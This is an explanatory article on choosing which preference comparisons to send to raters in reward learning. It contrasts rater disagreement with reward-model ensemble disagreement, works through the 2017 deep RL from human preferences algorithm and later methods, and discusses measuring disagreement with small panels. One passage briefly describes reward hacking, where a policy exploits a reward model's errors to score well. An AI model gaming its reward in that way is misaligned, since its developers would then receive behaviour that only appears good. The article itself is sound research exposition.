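# Rater disagreement as a guide to which preference comparisons to query in reward learning

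## Reward learning from comparisons, and two kinds of disagreement

Reward learning from human feedback is a way to train an AI system when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it, as with a graceful backflip by a simulated robot or a helpful answer to a medical question. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, a number that measures how well the system is doing, such as the score in a video game. An algorithm then adjusts the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions or words, to collect as much reward as possible. In reward learning, engineers instead collect people's judgements, fit a reward model to them (a neural network that scores each behaviour or answer), and train the policy on those scores. Developers of chat assistants use this method widely, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

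The judgements usually come as comparisons. A rater, usually a person but sometimes another AI model, sees two behaviours or two answers and says which is better. The rater's choice is the label, and a request for a label is a query. A policy can easily generate candidate pairs, but human labels take paid time, so designers want a signal for choosing which pairs to query. One obvious signal is disagreement, but the word is used for two quite different quantities, one measured on people and the other on models, and they are easy to confuse.

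### Why people compare instead of scoring

When raters score answers out of ten, they use the scale differently, so an average of their scores mixes the quality of the answer with the raters' habits. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare short video clips because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Later researchers often assume that comparing is easier, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes this as an assumption behind the format's popularity.

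Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption fairly directly in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, each expert working on one of three categories, both by scoring paintings from 1 to 5 and by choosing between pairs. Agreement among the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W (where 1 means identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings (45,900 against 3,750), which could by itself have increased agreement, but it was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

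Comparisons have drawbacks too. They rank paintings without showing whether the best one is any good, and Zhao and colleagues needed the scores to set an absolute scale. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models as raters, reports that side-by-side judgement amplifies small differences of tone or style and can produce circular preferences, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Comparisons also don't always train a better policy. In the 2017 experiments, they worked much better than scores on simulated robots, but neither format was consistently better on Atari games, a result that *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) includes in the mixed evidence on the question.

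### Fitting the reward model

A reward model gives out scores and a rater gives out choices, so training needs a rule that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

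This is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training then adjusts the network so that the labels it has seen become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison the loss is

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B. A tie can enter as y = ½.

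If a pair has scores r(A) = 1.2 and r(B) = 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the model gives A a probability of 0.69. The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the rater picks A and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if the rater picks B. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference is p − y, so a label changes the model more when the model gave that label a lower probability. Here, a label for A pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.31, and a label for B pushes them together with a strength of 0.69.

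Adding 5 to both scores would not change the result of this calculation. Comparisons can identify only differences between scores, as the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains.

Suppose that ten raters label the same pair and seven choose A. The total loss is lowest at p = 0.7, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.85. A five-to-five vote would make the two scores equal. The fitted model thus turns a split among raters into a small gap between scores, and the cause of the split cannot be recovered from that gap. The answers may be equally good, or half the raters may want something the other half dislikes. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds that a weak preference may mean that the pair was hard to judge. Liu and colleagues note that the basic formula assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism,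 which real groups of raters seldom do.

### From the reward model to a policy

Once fitted, the reward model stands in for the missing formula. The policy produces behaviour, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. With language models, developers usually maximise the expected score minus a penalty:

expected score − τ × KL(policy, reference policy)

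The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model, typically the same language model before this stage of training, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is used because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy under strong optimisation tends to find answers that score well because the reward model is wrong about them, a failure known as reward hacking. The choice of comparisons matters so much because a reward model's mistakes in a region that no label covers can affect which answers the policy learns to give.

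Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, the best-known alternative, applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy's own probabilities. It still learns from labelled comparisons, so developers must choose which pairs to send to raters.

### Active learning and query by committee

Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which the algorithm chooses which examples people label. For comparisons, a typical round runs as follows.

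1. The current policy, or a store of past answers, supplies a pool of unlabelled comparisons.
2. A selection rule (most papers call it an acquisition function) gives every candidate a number.
3. The candidates with the highest numbers form a batch, and raters label it.
4. Engineers add the labels to the training data, retrain the reward model and begin again, until the budget runs out.

The natural baseline is the same number of comparisons chosen at random. Settles's *Active Learning Literature Survey* (2010) gives the example of a program that sorts newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey. It classified 81% of posts correctly after 30 labels on the posts it was least certain about, compared with 73% after 30 labels on random posts. For preferences, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent gains in reward model accuracy over existing methods.

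Selection by disagreement goes back to *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992). They trained several models, the committee, on the same labelled data and queried an input on which the members split evenly. Their simplest case is a guessing game. A teacher holds a hidden number between 0 and 1, and the learner guesses a number and is told whether the guess is too high or too low. After a few answers the learner knows only that the hidden number lies in some interval, and each committee member is a random guess from that interval. If the learner guesses a number outside the interval, all the members predict the same reply and the learner gains nothing from it. A number that splits the committee in half lies near the middle of the interval, so the reply rules out about half of the interval.

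The relevant quantity is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty from one more label. A query that exactly halves the interval gains one bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can carry, and a large committee comes close to that. Ten exact halvings shrink the interval to 1/1024 of its original length, whereas ten random queries leave a sixth of it on average. Seung and colleagues found the same contrast for the perceptron, a simple one-layer classifier whose error fell exponentially with committee queries and much more slowly with random ones. They left open how far this extends beyond such toy models.

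The teacher in this theory is a single source that never errs, and some model in the family matches it exactly. Under those conditions, a committee splits only when the data so far leave the answer open, and one label settles it. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, point out that active learning in general still assumes that each item has one true label and that the labeller supplies it without noise. However, preferences among answers often have no single true label.

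Recent work on reward learning still relies on the same assumption. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests methods that select comparisons by how much models disagree about them, and its main experiments take their labels from a program that always prefers the behaviour with the higher reward. When the same methods learned from crowd-sourced human labels, none did better with active selection than with random selection. This is one set of experiments, and all the methods fitted the human labels poorly, but it is a reason to be cautious about results from flawless labellers.

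### Two signals with one name

Rater disagreement is the variance of the labels that different raters give to the same comparison. If a share q of the raters choose A, the variance is q(1 − q), which ranges from 0 for a unanimous vote to 0.25 for an even split. A contested comparison is one on which raters disagree.

Ensemble disagreement is the variance of several reward models' predictions for the same comparison. Each model predicts the probability that a rater will prefer A, and the variance is the average squared distance of those probabilities from their mean. The table shows both kinds of disagreement for four invented comparisons, with ten raters and three reward models.

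| Comparison | Raters choosing A | Rater disagreement | Models' probabilities for A | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A right and a wrong answer to an easy sum | 10 of 10 | 0.00 | 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Two jokes of a familiar kind | 5 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.00 |
| A right and a wrong translation from a language rare in the training data | 10 of 10 | 0.00 | 0.15, 0.55, 0.95 | 0.11 |
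| Two poems in that rare language | 5 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.20, 0.45, 0.85 | 0.07 |

Rater disagreement and ensemble disagreement differ for the jokes and the translations. Raters split over the jokes, but the models agree that the vote will be close, perhaps because they have learned from many similar votes. The raters' split is label noise, the part of the uncertainty that remains however much data the models see. The raters all agree on the translations, but the models differ because they have seen few examples. This is model uncertainty, which more data would remove. A selection rule based on rater disagreement would favour the jokes and the poems, while one based on ensemble disagreement would favour the translations and the poems.

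Christiano and colleagues used ensemble disagreement to choose queries. They selected the pairs on which their reward models' predictions varied most, and did not use disagreement among human raters.

The distinction would matter little if the two signals coincided in practice. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) tests this for image classification. On CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs each labeled by about fifty people, eight classifiers were unanimous on 78% of the images that divided people. That figure probably overstates the gap, since one dissenting vote is enough to count an image as divided. But the rank correlation between the two kinds of disagreement, which accounts for the size of the split, was only 0.32, and it was 0.42 on a set of facial expressions. Reward models may behave differently from image classifiers, particularly if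 their training data contain split votes, but using one signal in place of the other would still require measuring both first.

### The first label

Engineers can compute ensemble disagreement for any pair before anyone has labelled it, by running the models. Rater disagreement requires labels from at least two people, so engineers cannot use it alone to decide which unlabelled pairs to query. With no labels, there is no share q to put into the formula. With one label, q is either 0 or 1, and the formula returns zero however contested the pair would later prove to be. Measuring rater disagreement also uses some of the labels it is supposed to save, since 10,000 labels cover 10,000 comparisons once or 5,000 comparisons twice.

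*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that few preference datasets keep several raters' labels for the same item. PRISM, a collection of human feedback on chatbots, assigns one participant to each conversation, so rater disagreement is undefined. HelpSteer2 provides only aggregated scores. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had to discard most of one dataset because only one person had labelled each of those comparisons. MultiPref is an exception, with 10,461 comparisons and four labels on each, two from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. Disagreement was common there, with the two experts differing on 50.1% of the items.

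Rater disagreement can therefore help decide which items get a second or third label, or the selection rule can use a forecast of that disagreement. Gruber and colleagues describe a method in which engineers first train a model to predict how much raters will disagree about an item, then query the items where that prediction differs most from the main model's uncertainty. The forecasting model must learn from items with several labels each, so somebody has to choose those items and pay for their labels first.

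## How deep reinforcement learning from human preferences selected its queries

Later research on reward learning for robots and games usually starts from Christiano and colleagues' 2017 algorithm, including its rule for choosing queries by ensemble disagreement.

### The training loop

Policy training, query selection and reward model training ran in parallel. Christiano and colleagues drew candidate clips from the policy's latest behaviour, so the pool of possible queries changed as the policy improved.

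The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds, or 25 time steps, for Atari. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per answer but less per frame, and raters needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clip length at which judging time increased roughly linearly with length.

The rater can pick the left clip, pick the right clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". A tie enters the loss as y = ½, and "can't tell" keeps the pair out of the data. A reward model scores every time step, so the difference that goes into the Bradley–Terry formula is a difference between two sums:

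d = (sum of r over the left clip) − (sum of r over the right clip)

The ensemble has three reward models, which the paper calls predictors. Each one trains on its own resample of the answers. If the database holds 700 answers, each model gets 700 random draws from it with replacement, so some answers appear several times and about 37% do not appear. Because the models learn from slightly different data, their predictions tend to diverge where few answers are relevant. To reward the policy, the algorithm puts the three models' outputs on a common scale and averages them.

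The training step also assumes a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. If the scores imply a probability p for the left clip, the loss uses 0.9p + 0.05 instead, which stays between 0.05 and 0.95. If a model gives the left clip a probability of 0.999 and the rater presses the wrong key, this adjustment reduces the loss from 6.9 to about 3.0, so the mistake affects training less. But the assumed error rate is the same for every comparison and every rater, so it cannot identify a pair on which people disagree because they want different things.

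At the start of training, a quarter of all comparisons on the robotics tasks and the first 500 on Atari showed the behaviour of an untrained policy. The query rate then fell during training, so that the reward model would be usable early and could still adapt when the policy reached new situations.

### One selection round

The algorithm draws ten times as many candidate pairs as a rater will see, such as 500 for a batch of 50 queries, and keeps those with the highest ensemble disagreement.

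The table uses invented numbers to show a smaller round, in which one of four candidates is selected. The clips show Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move to the right.

| Candidate | Left clip | Right clip | Models' probabilities for left | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hops to the right | Falls over | 0.90, 0.93, 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | Ordinary hop | Almost the same hop | 0.47, 0.50, 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.0006 |
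| 3 | High hop on the spot | Low shuffle to the right | 0.20, 0.55, 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.0817 |
| 4 | Long dive forward | Slow, steady hop | 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.0150 |

For candidate 3, the predictions lie 0.35 below the mean, at the mean and 0.35 above it. The squared distances are 0.1225, 0 and 0.1225, which average 0.0817. This is the highest variance, so candidate 3 goes to the rater. Candidates 1 and 2 have the same low variance, although the models predict a nearly certain answer for the first and even odds for the second. The 10% assumption would not change the order, since it multiplies every variance by 0.81.

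The rater's instructions for Hopper prioritize movement to the right over height, so the rater should choose the right-hand clip. That label changes the first model least and the third model most, because the third gave the left-hand clip a probability of 0.90. After training, the three predictions should be closer together, and similar pairs will be less likely to be selected in the next round.

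A variance calculated from three numbers, as in this example, is a rough estimate, and a different resample could easily reorder candidates whose variances are closer than these. The rule also scores each pair separately, so a larger batch could contain several near-duplicates of candidate 3.

### Where the rule came from

The 2017 paper describes its rule as similar to one in *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014). *Active Reward Learning* taught a robot hand to grasp a box by asking a human expert to give some of its attempts numerical ratings, rather than compare them. The reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a mean and a variance directly, without an ensemble. The variance grows with distance from the attempts the expert has already rated.

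The robot did not simply ask about the attempt with the highest variance. A selection rule first nominated an attempt, usually one that might turn out to be very good. The robot then asked for a rating only if

σ / √β > λ

where σ is the model's uncertainty about the reward, β is the estimated variance of the noise in the expert's ratings, and λ is a threshold that the engineers set. When λ is 1, the model must be more uncertain than the expert is noisy before it asks. In a simulated reaching task, raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of queries with a moderate loss of performance, and much higher values stopped the robot from learning.

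On the real robot, Daniel and colleagues ran three trials of 150 grasps each, which needed only 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The third trial needed the most because a thumb joint broke partway through. The robot had to find a new grip and tried grasps unlike those the expert had rated, so the number of queries jumped, as it should when queries depend on the model's uncertainty.

The 2017 selection rule has no term for label noise, unlike the 2014 threshold, which compares model uncertainty with label noise. The assumption that 10% of answers are random affects how the models fit the labels, but not the choice among candidates. Even the 2014 rule could not have recognised an item on which raters disagree, because it used one noise level for all attempts and learned from one expert at a time.

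In a journal version, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) pointed out that a rating can improve the reward model in a region the policy no longer visits, without improving the robot's behaviour. Their new rule, expected policy divergence, therefore scores a query by how much the answer is likely to change the policy. Christiano and colleagues described a related ideal, querying by expected value of information, which is the improvement in the outcome that one more answer should bring. They called their own rule "a crude approximation" and left the better one to future work.

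### The ablation against random queries

To see what the selection rule contributed, Christiano and colleagues ran an ablation that replaced it with uniformly random choice and kept the ensemble. They averaged five runs of 700 labels each on the robotics tasks and three runs of 5,500 labels each on Atari. A program supplied all the labels by always preferring the clip with the higher true reward.

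In some tasks, the selection rule performed worse than random choice. The text does not name these tasks or give the size of the loss, and the results for each task appear only as learning curves. With three or five runs per curve, a small gain or loss would be hard to distinguish from chance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the rule improves performance in general, although it does not show that the rule is useless.

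A second ablation trained a single reward model, and it also used random queries because measuring disagreement requires more than one model. It therefore removed both the selection rule and the averaging across models, so only the first ablation isolates the effect of the rule.

The timing of the queries had a clearer effect than their selection. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training, the policy sometimes learned bizarre behaviour. In Pong, for instance, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model was trained only on early play, so it captured only part of the true reward. Random queries spread throughout training avoid this problem, which makes random choice a fairly strong baseline.

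The potential savings were also small. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing for one Atari run. Halving the number of labels would have saved only about $18. The savings would be much larger if the raters were doctors or programmers, whose time costs more.

### The human raters

The researchers also trained policies on labels from people, mostly contractors who did not know the algorithm. The contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs, spending three to five seconds on each. Before comparing Atari clips, they played the game for five minutes. They also received written guides on what counted as good behaviour and how to break ties, with instructions to judge only what they saw in the clip.

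Such instructions leave little room for differences of taste, unlike a request to judge which of two political essays is better. Two contractors who follow the Hopper guide should agree on most pairs, and any disagreements probably come from mistakes and close calls.

The database stores one judgement per comparison, and the algorithm has no step that sends the same pair to a second person. The selection rule therefore could not use disagreement between raters. A tie is not such a disagreement, because it records one person's view that two clips are equally good.

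On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap: labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors who worked on the same run, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated labels on a narrow range of situations. The conference version of the paper omits this explanation. Since each human result comes from a single run and no pair has two labels, the data cannot show how much of the gap is due to inconsistency.

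Human labels were worse than synthetic labels on some tasks but clearly better on the Ant task, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. This was apparently because raters had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright, so they were in effect teaching a slightly different and more helpful reward.

### What synthetic labels leave out

The program that labelled the comparisons in the ablation is always consistent, so any disagreement among the three models comes from missing data or the models' own limits.

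With human labels, disagreement among people can leak into disagreement among models. Suppose the database holds ten almost identical comparisons with one label each, and the raters have split five to five. One model's resample might contain seven votes for the left clip and another's only three. If each model simply reproduces the share in its own sample, the variance between models will be about

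q(1 − q) / n

where q is the share of raters who chose the left clip and n is the number of labels. This is rater disagreement divided by n, or 0.25/10 = 0.025, which is more than the variance of candidate 4 in the table above. If all ten labels agreed, as they would with the program, every resample would contain the same answer and the variance would be zero.

In real networks, training on one comparison also changes predictions for others, so the formula is only a guide. It does suggest that ensemble disagreement could steer queries towards contested comparisons early on, and less so as labels accumulate. With 100 labels, the variance would be only 0.0025. The ablation cannot show whether the extra labels would be worth collecting, because its data contain no contested comparisons. For the same reason, an advantage over random queries on synthetic labels might shrink, disappear or grow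 with labels from real people.

### The 2018 Atari follow-up

Several of the same researchers dropped the rule a year later. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), the reward model learned from human demonstrations as well as comparisons on nine games, with up to 6,800 labels per run, and the algorithm picked clips uniformly at random. The researchers wrote that they would ideally have used the reward model's uncertainty, but that the ensemble had slowed training without improving on random choice. They give no figures for this comparison. They also went back to a single reward model, so there was no ensemble disagreement to measure.

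Ibarz and colleagues kept the assumption of 10% random answers, and their study gives some idea of how realistic it was. A rater who answers at random 10% of the time will be wrong on about 5% of clear pairs, since half of the random answers will be right. The study found mistake rates between 5% and 10% in its human-labelled runs. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors at these rates to synthetic labels, performance fell little in most games but significantly in Montezuma's Revenge.

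Some of the human labels deliberately departed from the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human rater penalised deaths, which the score does not, and this produced a passive policy. In Pong and Breakout, the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. A second rater with other priorities would have given different labels without being careless, and a fixed error rate does not distinguish differing priorities from carelessness.

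### PEBBLE

The rule did better in *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), an algorithm for simulated robots. Before any queries, PEBBLE lets the robot explore on its own and rewards it for reaching unfamiliar states. This makes the candidate comparisons more varied, which a selection rule cannot do by itself. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and even the best pair from a thousand such clips is unlikely to improve a reward model much.

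Lee and colleagues also explain that they did not use expected value of information because it is intractable to compute. It requires working out how each possible answer would change the policy, then averaging over everything the new policy might do. They instead compared three options that require less computation: random choice, ensemble disagreement, and the entropy of the predicted answer. Entropy is highest when the predicted probability is 0.5, so the entropy rule selects the pairs with predictions closest to even.

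Entropy and ensemble disagreement can favour different pairs. If the mean predictions in the Hopper table are treated as one model's output, the entropies of the four candidates are 0.37, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.81 bits. The entropy rule would choose candidate 2, the two almost identical hops, by a small margin over candidate 3. All three models already predict close to even odds for candidate 2, so the label may only confirm that prediction. With human raters, this rule would also tend to select comparisons on which the model has correctly learned that raters disagree.

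In the experiments, a program again supplied flawless labels, and each curve averaged ten runs, more than in 2017. Both rules based on uncertainty beat random choice on Quadruped, a four-legged walking task and the hardest of the three locomotion tasks, but neither helped on the simpler Walker and Cheetah tasks. With a robot arm, the rules made little difference on closing a drawer or opening a window but generally improved results on the other tasks. Task difficulty may explain part of the mixed record, since careful selection can add little when a reward is easy to learn. PEBBLE used entropy as its default rule.

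### B-Pref and teachers that err

A benchmark from largely the same group dealt with part of the problem of perfect labels. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated teachers with different human weaknesses. Most of them are variations on the Bradley–Terry formula with an added factor, β:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βD))

Here D is the difference in true reward between the clips, and β measures how reliably the teacher follows that difference. This β is unrelated to the noise term in the 2014 rule. A very large β gives the flawless teacher, and β = 0 gives random answers. The "Stoc" teacher has β = 1. The "Mistake" teacher reverses the correct answer 10% of the time. Other teachers give more weight to the end of a clip, call a tie when the rewards are close, or skip a pair when neither clip shows anything good.

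The unreliable teachers produce something like rater disagreement, although each answers a comparison only once. If many copies of the Mistake teacher labelled the same pair, the variance of their answers would be 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, however hard the pair was. Copies of the Stoc teacher would disagree most when the two clips were nearly equal in true reward. But all the copies would share the same true reward, and no teacher in the benchmark represents a group whose members want different things.

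Lee and colleagues compared selection rules only on Quadruped, where ensemble disagreement and entropy beat random choice. They also tried a coverage rule, which reduces near-duplicates in a batch by picking pairs that are unlike one another, but it did no better than random choice and slowed selection down. In their discussion, they do not say whether the advantage of the uncertainty-based rules shrinks when the teacher errs, which is the question that matters most to a designer working with human raters.

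Wrong labels seriously hurt performance overall. Both PEBBLE and a reimplementation of the 2017 method often performed poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, even though they used ensemble disagreement to choose queries. Training on softened labels (0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0) gave only marginal gains in a test on Walker with the Mistake teacher. This softening resembles the 2017 adjustment for random answers, but it changes the labels instead of the predictions.

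With the teacher that can declare ties, the uncertainty-based rules received more ties than random selection did, yet they trained better policies. The researchers suggest that high-uncertainty queries are very informative even when the answer is a tie. But a tie from this teacher consistently means that two clips are about equally good. A single label from a divided group of people is much less informative, because it records one side's preference without showing that the group is split.

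### Later uses of the ensemble

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also used the ensemble to guide exploration. Their method adds the standard deviation of three reward models' scores to the policy's reward as a bonus, which encourages the robot to try behaviour on which the models disagree. The bonus fades as training continues. On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, average success with 10,000 labels rose from 80% to 100%. On a door-unlocking task with 5,000 labels, it rose from 66% to 80%, but the runs varied so much that this gain could be chance.

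The paper also shows how easily the two kinds of disagreement can be confused. Liang and colleagues write that disagreement between reward models "reflects uncertainty in tailored human feedback", although a program with perfectly consistent preferences supplied the labels. They explain elsewhere that they mean uncertainty about states and actions for which the models have seen few preferences, which is model uncertainty.

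Variance across a few small networks is now mainly used as a baseline. Newer selection rules often estimate information gain instead, and many of them choose comparisons between language model answers, labeled by people with real differences of opinion. Robotics and control research still uses ensemble disagreement, and the 2026 study of subspace inference still tested rules of this kind.

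## Measuring disagreement among raters

When several raters each choose A or B in the same comparison, the variance of their choices, q(1 − q), measures their disagreement, where q is the share who chose A. Doubling the variance gives the chance that two people drawn at random from a large population would choose differently, which is often easier to picture. If 90% of people would choose A, the variance is 0.09 and two raters would differ 18% of the time.

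Many datasets also record how strongly each rater preferred the chosen answer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used scores from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Engineers can then compute the variance of the scores or their entropy:

entropy = −(sum of p log₂ p over all the scores that raters used)

where p is the share of raters who gave a particular score. For plain choices, variance and entropy put comparisons in the same order, because both peak at an even split. For graded scores they can differ a lot. The table shows five invented comparisons with four raters each.

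| Scores | Variance of choices | Variance of scores | Entropy of scores (bits) | Opposition index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +3, +3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −1, −1, +1, +1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −3, −3, +3, +3 | 0.25 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −3, +3, +3, +3 | 0.19 | 6.75 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| −2, −1, +1, +2 | 0.25 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.25 |

The first two comparisons have the same score variance, although everyone prefers the same answer in one and the raters split in the other. Entropy ignores the distance between scores, so it cannot separate the first three comparisons, and it is highest for the last one, where opinions are fairly moderate. The final column uses a measure that Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, proposed for finding two opposed camps:

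opposition index = 2 × min(low, high) × (1 − middle)

Here, low, middle and high are the shares of raters in each part of the scale. The table counts −3 and −2 as low and +2 and +3 as high. These boundaries are a choice, and different ones would change the index.

Rules for strong disagreement differ too. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar scores for each comparison and discarded the comparison if those three spanned more than two points. Scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the rule discards that comparison. But the fourth comparison in the table would be kept with a score of +3, because the rule removes the one rater who strongly disagreed. The variance of choices is probably the safest default for choosing queries, because it uses the same information as the Bradley–Terry loss, which is only which answer each rater preferred.

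### Ties and different uses of the scale

Suppose two raters choose A and two call the comparison a tie. Counting each tie as ½ gives a variance of 0.06, and dropping the ties gives zero. If the interface forces the undecided raters to choose, the variance could range from 0 to 0.25, depending on what they choose.

Ties can account for most of the disagreement in a dataset. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had six people compare the same 120 pairs of answers for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, a study of language models as raters. They left out one person who agreed less with the others, which reduces the measured disagreement. Among the remaining five, 63% of the disagreements were between a rater who called a tie and one who picked a side. When two raters both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).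 These raters disagreed more often about whether a gap in quality was large enough to matter than about which answer was better.

The treatment of ties can greatly affect measured disagreement. Jha counted how often the majority label from MultiPref's two experts and the majority label from its two crowdworkers favored opposite responses. This happened 2.5% of the time when every split within a group counted as a tie, and 29.8% of the time when a split counted as a vote for A if either rater chose A, and otherwise as a vote for B.

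Some researchers leave out the middle option to encourage raters to choose a side. Wang and colleagues did this, and so did Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, had programmers compare pieces of code on a six-point scale. Omitting the middle option gives more decisive labels, but it also makes raters split on some pairs that are nearly tied.

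Raters also differ in how they use a scale. If one rater always answers ±3 and another always answers ±1, the variance of their scores is 1 on every comparison, even if they always prefer the same answer. Such habits can be stable. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports that some raters repeatedly applied emotion labels more sparingly than others. Engineers can divide each rater's scores by their typical size, provided that the dataset identifies raters and each has labelled enough comparisons. Mixing people and AI models requires particular care, because Mokhova and colleagues found that most of the models they tested favoured the ends of the scale, while the human experts spread their answers more evenly.

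Missing labels can also hide disagreement. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters could skip a comparison they felt unable to judge, so agreement on some comparisons may look high only because the unsure raters skipped them.

### Sampling error with a few raters

Three raters give a very rough estimate of how divided a population is. If 90% of people would choose A, a panel of three still splits with probability 1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³ = 0.27. If people are evenly divided, all three raters agree by chance with probability 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25.

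The plain variance is also too low on average in a small panel, because the observed share q̂ fits the panel's own labels better than the true share does. With n raters, its average is (n − 1)/n times the true value, so three raters capture only two thirds of it. The unbiased estimate corrects for this:

v = n/(n − 1) × q̂(1 − q̂)

With three raters, v can only be 0 or 0.33, and 0.33 is above the maximum true variance of 0.25. The estimate is right only on average. For example, a pair that divides people 90:10 has a true variance of 0.09. It splits the panel 27% of the time, so v averages 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.09. The table shows how slowly the estimate converges.

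| Raters | 90:10 pair splits the panel | 50:50 pair looks unanimous | Standard error of v, 90:10 pair | Standard error of v, 50:50 pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 50% | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 27% | 25% | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 41% | 6% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.2% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 88% | almost never | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 99% | almost never | 0.03 | 0.01 |

If the rater population splits 90:10 on one pair and 50:50 on another, the true variances of the votes are 0.09 and 0.25, a difference of 0.16. With three raters per pair, the standard error of each variance estimate is nearly as large as that difference. Halving the error for the 90:10 pair takes about four times as many raters.

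The table also shows why engineers shouldn't call a comparison contested whenever any rater dissents. Under that definition, a clear comparison is more likely to count as contested when the panel is larger. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-analysed ratings of software and found unanimity on 30% to 64% of items with three raters, but on 8.5% and 21% with six. The items were of different kinds, so panel size probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

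The problem is worse when clear comparisons greatly outnumber contested ones, as they may. Suppose that 900 comparisons divide people 90:10 and 100 divide them evenly. A panel of three will split on about 243 of the clear comparisons and 75 of the even ones, so about three quarters of the comparisons that split the panel are clear ones. The unbiased estimate of variance is 0.33 for each of those 318 comparisons, but their average true variance is only 0.13. The estimate is too high because it is unbiased only for comparisons chosen before seeing their ratings, and these were chosen because their raters split.

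He and colleagues dealt with this selection effect by splitting six raters into two groups of three. They used one group's ratings to sort the items by disagreement and the other's to measure agreement within each level. The same precaution works for preference comparisons, but it requires extra labels.

Chance can also produce apparent differences between groups of raters. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Experts and crowdworkers may have different preferences, but a single population could also produce this much disagreement. If raters in one population split 80:20 on every comparison and never called a tie, two pairs drawn from it would choose opposite winners on about 11% of the comparisons where the raters within each pair agreed.

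Small panels of raters are much better at measuring average disagreement than at showing which comparisons are contested. With three raters on each of 1,000 comparisons, the sampling error in the average variance is only about 0.005. But a selection rule has to identify the contested comparisons, and small panels do that poorly.

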